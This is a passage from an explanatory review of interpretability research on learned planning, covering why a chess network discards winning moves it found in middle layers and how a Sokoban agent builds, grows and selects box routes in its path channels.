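The rating hardly improves in the middle layers, and more than half of the total gain comes after layer 10. The preferred moves also don't settle gradually on the final answer. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, layer 9 favoured checks and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. Only the full network chose the winning knight sacrifice. This is similar to the stack of heuristics with some search-like parts that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted.

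In many other puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the full network did not. After applying the earlier study's filter, Sandmann and his colleagues had 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the full network solved. They then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The target square of the third move was again unusually important, and zeroing the same single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. They concluded that look-ahead was working normally and that something else had overridden it.

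Look-ahead contributes to at least some of these discarded solutions. In puzzles where patching had found look-ahead and the second-to-last layer preferred the correct move, cutting the one connection in L12H12 removed that move from first place 29.9% of the time. Some of the middle layers' solutions could still be accidental, because these layers tend to favour captures and checks. More than three quarters of the correct moves in forgotten puzzles are captures, and a similar share are checks, so a crude preference for attacking would often find the right move without looking ahead. But in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still the network's first choice after the last attention step, very near the end of the computation.

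A learned preference for safe play appears to overrule them. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The researchers measured how much weight each layer gives to king safety, threats and similar concepts, and found that the late layers shift towards defence. They edited the activations at layer 13 to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edit raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than restore answers the network had already found.

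For each forgotten puzzle, the researchers gave Leela the position after the correct move and the position after the move it had preferred, and read its estimates of the chance of winning. It rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of these puzzles. Comparing the two estimates, which takes two extra forward passes, would therefore have corrected almost all of these errors. In the single pass that chooses a move, either the network does not make this comparison or other influences outweigh it.

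The training objective does not explain the forgetting. On each forgotten puzzle, the researchers ran the tree search that generates Leela's training data, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. The complete engine also solves these puzzles if it has enough time to search, but it needs more time with move suggestions from the final layer than with those from the layer before. In puzzles that the network already solves without search, the final layer's suggestions help the search instead.

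## Does a Sokoban agent trained without a world model form plans?

Unlike the chess network, a recurrent agent can carry an unfinished plan from one move to the next, and even sceptics thought such an agent might learn to search. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Its developers gave it no world model and trained it only by reward.

### Why Sokoban tests planning

A Sokoban player walks around a walled grid and tries to push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so many mistakes are permanent, such as pushing a box into a corner that isn't a target.

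In the small level below, @ marks the player, $ a box, o a target and # a wall. More walls surround the grid.

```
 .  .  #  #  #  #
 .  .  #  #  #  #
 @  $  o  .  $  o
 .  .  #  #  #  #
```

The tempting first move, pushing the nearer box right onto the target beside it, makes the level unsolvable because the box then blocks the only entrance to the corridor and the player can never get behind the second box. To solve the level, the player must go below the first box, push it up out of the way, enter the corridor, push the second box onto the far target, and then come back for the first. This takes 17 moves, and the far target is filled on the sixth.

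The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses a small amount for every step, which Taufeeque and colleagues set at 0.1, with a limit of 120 steps. The 17-move solution would then earn 10.3 points. An agent that made the tempting push and then wandered until it reached the step limit would get 1 point immediately but finish at −11.

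Researchers train the agents on about 900,000 computer-generated levels, each with four boxes and an 8-by-8 playing area, and test them on unseen levels. Two other sets, medium and hard, contain levels that earlier networks failed to solve in ten attempts, so a level labeled "hard" is hard for this kind of network but not necessarily for a search program.

### A network that goes over the board several times

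The agent's network is a DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It keeps activations in a grid that matches the board, so each square has its own list of numbers in each layer. The part of this memory that matters most here is the cell state, which has 32 numbers per square and layer. A layer updates it by

$$c_{\text{new}} = k \odot c_{\text{old}} + u \odot \tilde{c},$$

where $\tilde{c}$ is proposed new content, $k$ and $u$ set how much old content to keep and how much new content to add, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The network computes $k$, $u$ and $\tilde{c}$ for each square mainly from the three-by-three block around it, with the same weights everywhere on the board. Information therefore spreads mostly from neighbour to neighbour, although each layer also receives a summary of the whole board.

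One round through all the layers is a tick. The version that researchers have studied most, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs three ticks before each action:

$$s_t = F(F(F(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).$$

Here $s_{t-1}$ is everything the network has kept from the previous step, $i_t$ is its encoding of the current board, and $F$ is one tick. Every tick uses the same weights, so the network can repeat one procedure, unlike a feed-forward network. A final block then turns the whole grid into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. Nothing in this design lists possible moves, simulates the board or builds a tree.

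### What the behaviour showed

*An investigation of model-free planning* introduced the DRC and judged planning by an agent's behavior. By this standard, a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and benefit from extra time to think.

They compared the DRC with other networks, including some designed to imitate a planning algorithm. The results below are for new levels from the easiest set, after a billion training steps.

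| Network | Planning structure in the design | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | none | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep feed-forward network | none | 96% |
| Simpler feed-forward network | none | 92% |
| I2A | simulates future steps with a learned world model | 84% |
| ATreeC | computes in the shape of a search tree | 57% |
| VIN | imitates dynamic programming | 56% |

I2A's originally reported score was 90%, under somewhat different training conditions, which is still below all three networks with no planning structure. DRC(3,3) also generalised well. When trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for DRC(1,1), a smaller version with one layer and one tick. With seven boxes instead of four, the success rate fell by 3.5 points for DRC(3,3) and 18.5 points for DRC(1,1).

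To test the effect of extra time, the researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This improved its results on medium levels by about 5%. A recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not show this gain.

None of this required a plan inside the network. The ResNet solved 96% of the levels with no memory from one move to the next, so a high score can't show that an agent develops a plan over time. Checking whether extra time helps is a more specific test, but a network that used dead-end filling would pass it too. The researchers had set aside the question of mechanism by choosing a definition of planning broad enough to include a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

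### Two predictions for every square

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself in a DRC(3,3) agent that they trained for 250 million steps. They guessed that the agent would store its plan as local predictions spread over the board, because what happens on a Sokoban square depends on the squares next to it, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board.

They tested two such predictions. The agent's approach direction records whether the agent will later step onto a given square and, if so, from which side it will next arrive. The box push direction records whether a box will later leave the square and, if so, which way the next one will go. In the correct solution to the example level, the box push direction is "up" for the first box's square, "down" for the square above it, "right" for the second box's square and "never" for all other squares. After the first push, the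 label on the first box's original square changes to "right", because the box will return there and then leave to the right.

These labels depend on what the agent does in the rest of the level, so the researchers could assign them only after it had finished. They trained probes on 3,000 completed levels and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes on the network's cell state clearly beat the raw-board baseline, and adding the eight neighbouring squares as input hardly improved them. The network had apparently already gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored the result at the square concerned.

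When the decoded labels are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes that take boxes to targets. These routes often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow, but the box routes have far fewer than the agent's walking routes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent mainly works out where the boxes should go and adds its own steps where needed.

### Plans that change before the first move

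Five thinking steps give DRC(3,3) 15 extra ticks, during which the board does not change. Over 1,000 levels, the probes' F1 scores rose during these ticks, meaning that the decoded plan came to match the agent's later actions more closely. This shows that the plan settles, but not that it improves, since a bad plan that the agent carried out would also score well.

Bush and colleagues therefore also used levels with the same trap as the example above, where pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor, and varied the corridor's length. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. In several levels with the longest corridors, the decoded walking route first led to the push that blocks the corridor. During the thinking steps, another part of the route grew backwards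 from the far end of the corridor. Once it reached the entrance, the first part changed, and the agent pushed the box aside instead.

This is some of the best evidence that the agent takes consequences into account. The bad push causes harm at the far end of the corridor, and the agent avoids the push only after enough ticks for its plan to extend that far. A rule such as "never block a corridor" would not obviously need more time for a longer corridor.

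In other levels, the decoded plan first sent a box through a passage that the agent could not use because it could not get behind the box, then switched to a longer route. Sometimes the plan sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan did not always change. The network also formed routes from boxes to targets after the researchers removed the agent from the board, though some finished plans later faded.

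### Forcing the longer route

To test whether the plan guides behaviour, Bush and colleagues built two types of level, each with a short and a long route. In one type, the agent could take either route to the boxes, and in the other, it could push a box along either route to its target. They made 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each.

Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to the square at the start of the long route. They repeated the first edit at every step and stopped the second once the agent or box had passed that square. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

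| Layer edited | Walking route: probe vectors | Walking route: random vectors | Box route: probe vectors | Box route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates are higher for walking routes, but the random-vector baselines for these routes call for some caution. They varied so much that, in each layer, at least one of the five random sets must have diverted the agent in more than half of the levels. Apparently, disturbing the squares on the short path is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The result for box routes in the third layer is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there and the probe's vectors worked four times out of five.

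Plans decoded a few steps after the edits also showed the long route, including squares the researchers had not edited, so the edits probably did more than trigger the next move.

The ability to plan also seems to develop alongside the benefit from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose activations let probes read the two predictions more accurately also tended to solve more additional levels when given five thinking steps. The correlation was strong, but many things improve early in training, so it supports the causal tests but is weak evidence on its own. In a separate training run, Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million steps. After that, the benefit kept growing on hard levels but eventually declined on medium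 ones, perhaps because the network had learned better heuristics for them.

### Fifty steps ahead on hard levels

Handmade levels make plans easy to see but may also make planning look more orderly than it usually is. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) for about two billion steps and ran their probes on the hard set, where greedy play fails. They excluded the first five steps of each level because the plan is still forming then.

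Their box probe gave the correct direction for over 90% of the box moves the agent made, 50 steps before they happened. The probe's F1 score, which also penalizes arrows for moves that never happened, was 86.4%. Because the plan is a set of arrows on squares, the network only has to mark a square early and keep the mark in place to predict a move 50 steps ahead. It does not have to store a list of 50 actions.

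The researchers then tried to change the direction of individual box moves, and on average 49.3% of their edits had the intended effect. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box into a position from which it could never reach a target, and the agent tended not to carry those out. The researchers therefore also calculated a best-case figure, which counts a position as a success if at least one of the three alternative directions works without causing an obvious deadlock. This figure was 82.5%, but it is a much easier standard, because three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time. The average is the better guide to how well the edits work, and it is still far above the rates they achieved with their other probes, which were 5.5% for edits to the predicted next box and 4.6% for edits to the predicted next target.

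When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually dropped the inferior plan and formed a better one. In a nearly empty level, for example, they steered a box along a roundabout route for four steps. When they stopped on the fifth step, the agent took a shorter route from the box's new position instead of finishing the roundabout one. A network that merely replayed a stored route would have kept following it.

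### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that six thinking steps raised their network's success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, close to the gain of about 5% that *An investigation of model-free planning* reported for up to ten steps. Performance fell slightly beyond 16 steps.

The extra thinking time mostly prevents early mistakes. In levels that the agent could solve only with six thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too soon when it didn't have them. The shortest solutions were also longer in levels that needed more thinking steps, as one would expect if the agent extends a route piece by piece.

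The agent sometimes produces such delays itself. It walks in a small circle back to where it started without touching a box. Each step reduces the reward and the board ends up unchanged, so training should have removed this behaviour unless it was useful. Taufeeque and colleagues call it pacing and suggest that it gives the network time to improve its plan. They found 13,702 of these cycles in the medium levels, and most of the cycles began within the first five steps.

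The researchers tested the explanation in several ways. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. They also retrained the agent with an option to stand still, at a lower penalty than for moving. The lower that penalty was, the more often the agent stood still, while the total number of steps spent pacing or standing stayed about the same.

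The decoded plans support the same explanation. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at matching moments in other levels. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. Part of that difference may arise because a worse plan has more room to improve. The replacement experiments are stronger evidence because they show that the agent doesn't need the walking if it is given the time instead.

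The agent may pace because the network has learned to make harmless moves while its plan is incomplete, without any internal decision to stop and think. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes.

### Bigger boards

The DRC's layers can process a board of any size, but its final block accepts only the size it was trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that block with probes that read the next action at every square, plus a simple formula for combining their outputs. They trained only the replacement, then tested the network on a public collection of levels made for human players.

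| Board size | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| No side longer than 10 | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The network solved some levels with three or four times as many squares or boxes as those in training, including one that took 128 thinking steps. Its procedure clearly extends beyond its training boards, and most of it must lie in the repeated layers, since the replacement for the final block is so simple. But the network failed on most of the large levels, and extra thinking usually helped only for the first two to four steps. In at least one level, the agent succeeded with 16 thinking steps or fewer and failed with 32 or more, whereas a general search should not lose a solution it has already found when given more time.

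### Other networks and another game

Repeated ticks are not essential for planning. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC with nine layers and one tick per action, as well as in one with one layer and nine ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found a weaker version of the same behaviour in DRC(1,1). Their box probe reached an F1 score of 72.3% there but was worse at predicting distant moves. This network also paced in cycles, and thinking steps removed about 60% of them.

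A feed-forward ResNet also appears to form plans, which is more surprising because it keeps nothing between moves and must plan afresh in each forward pass. A box probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on its combined layers had an F1 score of 84.5% and predicted box moves 50 steps ahead about 80% of the time. Probes on single layers improved through the early and middle layers and reached a best score of 63.9%, which suggests that the network builds its plan from layer to layer. Unlike the DRC's plan, the ResNet's plan did not improve as the level went on. This evidence comes from probes, so it shows less about what the ResNet uses than the steering experiments show about the DRC. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban.

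There is much less evidence outside Sokoban. Bush and colleagues got preliminary probing results in Mini PacMan, a simplified game in which the player collects food while ghosts give chase. They left open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Sokoban is unusually favourable because the board's layout resembles that of the network's memory, nothing happens by chance, and the boxes and targets are obvious places for a plan to start and end.

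### One plan or several?

Bush and colleagues conclude that their agent's method strongly resembles "parallelized bidirectional search". In many levels, they saw routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until the two met, with several routes growing in the same tick. This method suits Sokoban because two short routes that meet in the middle are easier to find than one long one.

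However, search requires alternative ways to do the same job, and the routes that grow in parallel are usually for different boxes, which makes them parts of one plan. The repairs are closer to search, but the agent may only be fixing a single plan. Bush and colleagues present this part of their evidence as qualitative, and much of it is examples from handmade levels.

The repairs can also fail in simple cases. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level in which their agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes onto the same target. Bush and colleagues had taken the agent's ability to resolve such conflicts as a sign that it evaluates its plans.

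In October 2026, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) used the study by Bush and colleagues to test Station, an environment in which several AI agents do research together. The test also provided an unusual check on the study's findings. Chung worked on both studies. The agents received a trained Sokoban network and were asked whether it forms internal plans, but they had no access to the original paper or the web. Du and Chung divided the paper's findings into 11 parts, and a language model judged which of them the agents' reports contained. On average, the reports recovered 8.33 of the 11. They did best on the probing results and less well on interventions and how the network builds its plans. They did not recover the finding that the network plans from both ends.

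This is some independent support for the basic result, though the AI models may have seen the 2025 paper in training. Memory alone is unlikely to explain it, because other research systems running on the same kinds of models recovered less than a fifth of the findings. The agents did not find bidirectional planning, but this is weak evidence against it because they generally had trouble with deeper explanations of mechanisms.

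Taufeeque and colleagues looked more directly for the values the network would need to compare plans. They trained probes to predict the network's own estimate of future reward, which it produces alongside each move. A probe that read the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in this estimate, and one that read only averages over the board did almost as well. Probes that read single squares explained between 41% and 79%, depending on the layer. The researchers checked these by eye and saw no sign that they picked out the values of different routes.

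They think the successful probes were probably counting the squares the agent will step on. Each step reduces the reward by the same amount, so the plan's length almost determines the remaining reward. If so, the network has one plan, and the probes estimate that plan's value from its length.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, partly because they failed to find competing values. But their probes learned to predict the value of the current situation, and nobody had labels for the values of routes that the agent considered and rejected. To look for those values, researchers would have to find out what each part of the network does. The network keeps 32 numbers, called channels, for each square, and Taufeeque and colleagues had already noticed that some individual channels were as easy to interpret as anything their probes extracted. *Path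 Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studied individual channels in the same network and found some that directly represent the tendency of the agent or a box to move in a particular direction.

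## How does the Sokoban network build and choose a plan?

A probe combines many activations into one reading, so it can reveal a plan without revealing how the network produced it. To learn how, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, examined the DRC(3,3) network from the 2024 probe study channel by channel, then studied the weights that connect the channels. (They published a version of this work in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.) Although the network has only 1.28 million weights, about a hundredth as many as the small language model GPT-2, the researchers recovered only part of its algorithm. That part largely supports the comparison to bidirectional search that Bush and colleagues made after watching decoded plans grow.

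### Path channels

The network carries most of its information from one tick to the next in its hidden state, which it computes from the cell state $c$:

$$h = o \odot \tanh(c).$$

Here $o$ sets the strength and sign with which the network passes on the cell state at each square. When the researchers replaced the hidden state with its average values, the network solved no levels. Doing the same to the cell state at the start of each step cut performance by only 21%, so they focused on the hidden state.

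With 32 channels in each of three layers, the hidden state has 96 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. A path channel is one whose numbers are high on the squares from which a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. In the box-right channels, for example, a row of high values means that the network plans to push a box along that row to the right. (Some channels use low values instead of high ones, and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board. The researchers corrected for the shifts before they drew any maps.)

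| Group | Channels | What the channels represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | future box moves in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | future agent moves in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | future moves in several directions |
| Next action, local | 4 | the next move, at the agent's square |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | the next move, copied to every square |
| Objects | 8 | mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
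| Unlabelled | 21 | no clear meaning |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. The researchers labelled all 96 channels by inspection and then checked the labels. In one check, they tried to reproduce each channel's activations from the objects on the current board and the moves the agent later made. For box-movement channels, the average correlation with the real activations was 66%. It fell to 21% when they used only the current board, so these channels mostly contain information about the future.

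### How a path starts and grows

The network updates its channels with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies identically at every square. The kernels applied to the board image start the paths. In the box-right channels, they activate squares to the right of a box, where the box could go, and squares to the left of a target, from which a box could arrive. Each path therefore starts as separate segments, at the box and at the target.

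Other kernels then lengthen the segments. Let $R(x,y)$ be the box-right activation in column $x$ and row $y$, counting rows from the top, and let $D(x,y)$ be the box-down activation. Leaving out the gates, the layers and the other two directions, the update that Taufeeque and colleagues describe looks roughly like this:

$$\begin{aligned} R_{\text{new}}(x,y) = {} & s\,R(x,y) + a\,[R(x-1,y) + R(x+1,y)] \\ & + b\,[D(x,y-1) + D(x+1,y)] - q\,D(x,y) + e(x,y). \end{aligned}$$

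The terms with $a$ extend a path in a straight line. If a box will move right from the square on the left, it will arrive at this square and can continue right, which extends the path forward from the box. If a box will move right from the square on the right, it could have come from this square, which extends the path backward from the target. The terms with $b$ do the same for turns. A box that arrives from above can turn right here, and a box that has to move down from the square on the right could first move right from this square to get there.

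The researchers found that the straight-line weights are larger than the turning weights ($a > b$), so a path mostly continues straight ahead and turns when it can go no further. The last term, $e$, contains the network's information from the board. It is positive where a path can start and negative at walls and targets, where the extension kernels would otherwise continue the path into squares it should not enter. The terms with $s$ and $q$ matter when directions compete.

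The researchers call these kernels a transition model because they encode where a box will be after a push. The plan gets shorter as the agent carries it out. When the agent or a box reaches a new square, kernels that detect it there erase the move just made from the plan by adding a value of the opposite sign.

The kernels show the expected pattern more clearly on average than individually. When the researchers plotted the separate kernels that connect one box-down channel to another, many had the pattern but most did not. The simple rule describes the kernels' combined effect, and the network may also use the same weights for other things.

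### How a dead end disappears

The kernels that lengthen a path can also remove it, because they multiply negative numbers just as they multiply positive ones. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this on a 20-by-20 level in which the obvious route back from the target is a dead end. The path grew backwards from the target to a junction, where it could continue upwards or turn left. The straight-line kernels are stronger, so it continued upwards, turned when it hit a wall, and then hit a second wall.

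At the second wall, the box-right activation became strongly negative. The extension kernels passed the negative value back along the path, square by square, which weakened the upward route at the junction. The left turn then became stronger, and the path grew that way until it met the segment that had started at the box. The network had a correct route four steps (12 ticks) after reaching the second wall.

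To test this explanation, the researchers made the negative activations near the second wall positive. The network then kept the dead-end path, and its plan went straight through the wall. This shows that the distant wall had affected the choice at the junction through the negative activations, as the explanation predicts.

The maze network that Garriga-Alonso described to Filan uses a simpler version of this process. According to *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, which infers the method from pictures of the network's changing output, the network marks the start and goal with positive values and the dead ends with negative ones, then spreads both through the maze. The spread pauses at each junction until only one branch is undecided. This is enough for its loop-free mazes, but Sokoban boards often have open areas with several usable routes, and filling dead ends doesn't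 determine which one to take.

### Two equal routes, tick by tick

The researchers illustrate the choice with a box that has two equally good routes to its target. The arrows below sketch such a case. The box starts in the top left corner, and o marks the target.

```
 Down, then right      Right, then down

  v  .  .  .            >  >  >  v
  v  .  .  .            .  .  .  v
  v  .  .  .            .  .  .  v
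  >  >  >  o            .  .  .  o
```

On the box's square, one route needs a push down and the other a push to the right. The eight ticks in the table cover two full steps and most of a third step.

| Tick | What happens in the box-movement channels |
|---|---|
| 2 | Both routes are visible, and "down" and "right" are about equally strong on the box's square. |
| 3 to 5 | The segments grow from both ends and turn corners. |
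| 6 | "Down" wins on the box's square. |
| 7 to 8 | The remaining segments finish growing. |

"Down" wins because the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another on the same square, as the term with $q$ does in the simplified rule. Each direction also reinforces itself, through the term with $s$. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. Averaged over the kernels, the self-reinforcing weight is about 0.5 and the inhibiting weight about 0.2. If nothing else affected the two activations $d$ (down) and $r$ (right), each update would give

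$$d_{\text{new}} = 0.5\,d - 0.2\,r, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = 0.5\,r - 0.2\,d.$$

Subtracting and adding the two equations shows that each update multiplies the gap $d - r$ by 0.7 and the total $d + r$ by 0.3. The gap as a share of the total therefore more than doubles with every update. If "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, the gap starts at 4% of the total and grows to 9%, 22% and 51% over the first three updates. At the fourth, "right" becomes negative. In the real network, other inputs keep the total from shrinking like this, and nonlinear functions limit how large the activations can get.

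Without the inhibition, the gap would stay at 4% of the total. When the researchers removed the inhibition in the network by setting the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes remained active. An exact tie would also never end in this simple model, but the network breaks ties because "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does.

This example is good evidence that the network can represent two complete routes at once and select one, but the network does little to evaluate them here. The routes are equally good, a fixed preference for "down" decides between them, and the network settles on one two ticks before the segments finish growing. The level with the dead end is more informative about evaluation, because what lay at the far end of a route changed the network's decision.

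The average weights between directions started with the opposite of the winner-takes-all pattern, but had switched to it after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Later training made the weights larger without changing the pattern.

### Storing a plan for later and acting on the current one

The network has short-term path channels for moves in roughly the next ten steps and long-term path channels for later moves. The winner-takes-all mechanism acts only among the short-term channels. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times, one going right and the other going down later. If the mechanism acted on every path channel, the inhibition would delete one of these moves.

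The researchers measured how well each kind of channel predicts moves using a score called AUC, which is the probability that a channel is more active on a randomly chosen square where the move will happen than on one where it won't. Guessing would score 50%. The short-term channels score over 95% for box moves in the next ten steps. Beyond that, the long-term channels predict better, and their scores approach or exceed 95% for moves up to 50 steps ahead.

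In the two-box example, a long-term channel holds the later "down" and a short-term channel holds "right". While "right" is active, it keeps a gate ($u$ in the formula for the cell state) closed, so "down" can't enter the short-term channel. When the first box moves right, the "right" activation disappears, the gate opens, and "down" moves into the short-term channel. The researchers confirmed the timing by averaging over many squares where two such moves occur.

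The network also turns its plan for the boxes into steps for the agent. Kernels copy the box path into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent pushes from behind. These channels also have their own straight-line extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box. The local next-action channels then select the move at the agent's current square, and the pooled channels copy it across the board for the final block to read. This supports Bush and colleagues' guess that the agent plans mainly for the boxes.

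The growth of paths over several ticks would explain why this network benefits from thinking steps and needs more of them for longer corridors. Because the hidden state persists, a path that is incomplete when the agent moves can keep growing afterwards. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports consistent results from Sokoban agents with a related design. Agents with memory did best with two to four layers, whereas agents without memory benefited from more layers. A shallower agent with memory planned less at first but caught up over the next few steps.

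### Do the activations work as values?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues did not find the network representing two plans at once, or a value attached to each plan. In the level with two equal routes, the network does represent two plans at once. The 2025 study proposes that the path activations themselves serve as the values. The active channel on a square represents the direction of the move, and the strength of its activation represents how promising the move is. The network would then not need a separate list of values, which the earlier probes were designed to find.

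The activations behave like values in two ways. The extension kernels carry positive and negative activation along a path, so what happens at one end affects the other, and the winner-takes-all mechanism keeps the direction with the largest activation. The best evidence for this interpretation is the experiment at the second wall. The researchers changed only the rating of a failed route, and the network then kept that route, as we would expect if it compares plans by their ratings. The network meets the definition of search used here because it forms several partial plans and selects among them, and their predicted outcomes affect the selection.

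An ordinary search program such as A\* calculates one cost for each partial route. In the DRC, however, every square along a route has its own activation, and these activations influence one another in both directions. The route's effective value is the state they settle into, so no single number can be read off as the value of route A.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations do not represent a route's length, so they also leave out the reward's penalty for each step. The network still tends to take short routes because they connect first. If every segment grew by one square per update from each end, a six-push route would connect after three updates and a ten-push route after five. By then the shorter route could already have suppressed the longer one.

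Taufeeque and colleagues have described the result with varying confidence. The title of *Interpreting learned search* mentions a transition model and a value function, and the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer. Their conference slides describe the value function as "sort of a value function". The published abstract does not mention a value function, and it describes the kernels as part of a transition model and the algorithm as "planning-like". The experiments better support the more cautious wording, because they show that activations determine which route the network keeps but not that they estimate how much reward a route will bring.

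### Testing the account on ordinary levels

To measure how much the path channels contribute in normal play, the researchers erased the accumulated memory of selected channels while the network played medium-difficulty levels. At each step, they replaced those channels' values with what the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still do short calculations but could not accumulate information over several steps.

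| Channels that lost their memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

There are more path channels than other channels, so the middle row allows a fair comparison, with 37 channels of each kind. The fall was about four times as large for path channels. The plan therefore seems to be mostly in the path channels, as the researchers say, although the 10.5% fall for the other channels means that they also store something useful.

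They also tried to change the agent's next move by editing channels according to their labels, using 10,000 moments from ordinary levels.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Local next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels only | 53.2% |
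| Using the 2024 probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Using the 2024 probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

All of these are best-case figures, in the sense used in the 2024 study. The first two rows are weak evidence about planning because those channels come just before the final output. For box moves, the channels do only slightly better than the older probe, and the difference is within the margins of error. For agent moves, the channels do much better, and the researchers think even 53.2% understates their effect. These channels control the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

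Using an explanation to repair a failure is a more demanding test of it. The researchers tried this on the large zigzag corridors that the network had failed to solve in 2024. If paths grow by passing activation from square to square, the activation may fade before it reaches the other end. For example, if it kept 80% of its strength at each square, only 3.5% would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 80% to 96%, leaving 54% after 15 squares.

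Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that carry the hidden state between layers and ticks by 1.2, with no further training. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. They also enlarged the dead-end level to 40 by 40. The original network's plan faded there after 10 to 15 squares, but with larger weights the path reached far enough for the network to solve the level. The factor for this level is 1.4 in the paper's main text, but according to an appendix, 1.2 solved it and 1.4 sent the agent into a loop. A factor of 1.4 would make the activation in the illustration grow by 12% at every square, so too large a factor could plausibly cause new problems.

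The repair shows that at least some failures on large boards come from fading signals rather than from a procedure that works only on small boards. The repair is not very specific, because the scaled weights include those for inhibition and pruning. It also succeeded on levels built to need long paths, so the successes don't show that larger weights would help on large boards in general.

The same structures appeared in four other DRC(3,3) networks that started training from different random weights. To avoid labelling each network's channels by hand, the researchers wrote a program that classified channels by how well they predicted future moves. It found 21 to 28 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels in each network. All four had long-term and short-term channels and similar straight-line extension kernels, and most had the winner-takes-all pattern. On the network with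 known labels, the program's F1 score for path channels was only 73.7%, so these counts are approximate.

### Comparison with textbook bidirectional search

*Bidirectional Search for Longest Paths* (2026) describes a standard bidirectional search as one that runs forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two frontiers meet. For each direction, the algorithm keeps a list of the states it could extend next. *Front-to-End Bidirectional Heuristic Search with Near-Optimal Node Expansions* (2017) lists the algorithm's inputs as the start, the goal, the cost of each move, a function that returns the states reachable from a given state, and a function that returns the states that lead to it.

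The forward and backward extension kernels play the part of these last two functions. There are also large differences.

| | Textbook search | DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|
| What it extends | states of the whole problem | a separate path for each box |
| Order of extension | usually the most promising state first | many segments at once, straight before turning |
| Dead ends | have no successors to add to the list | negative values erase the path |
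| Choice of route | lowest total cost | strongest activation |
| Shortest route guaranteed? | yes, in some versions | no |

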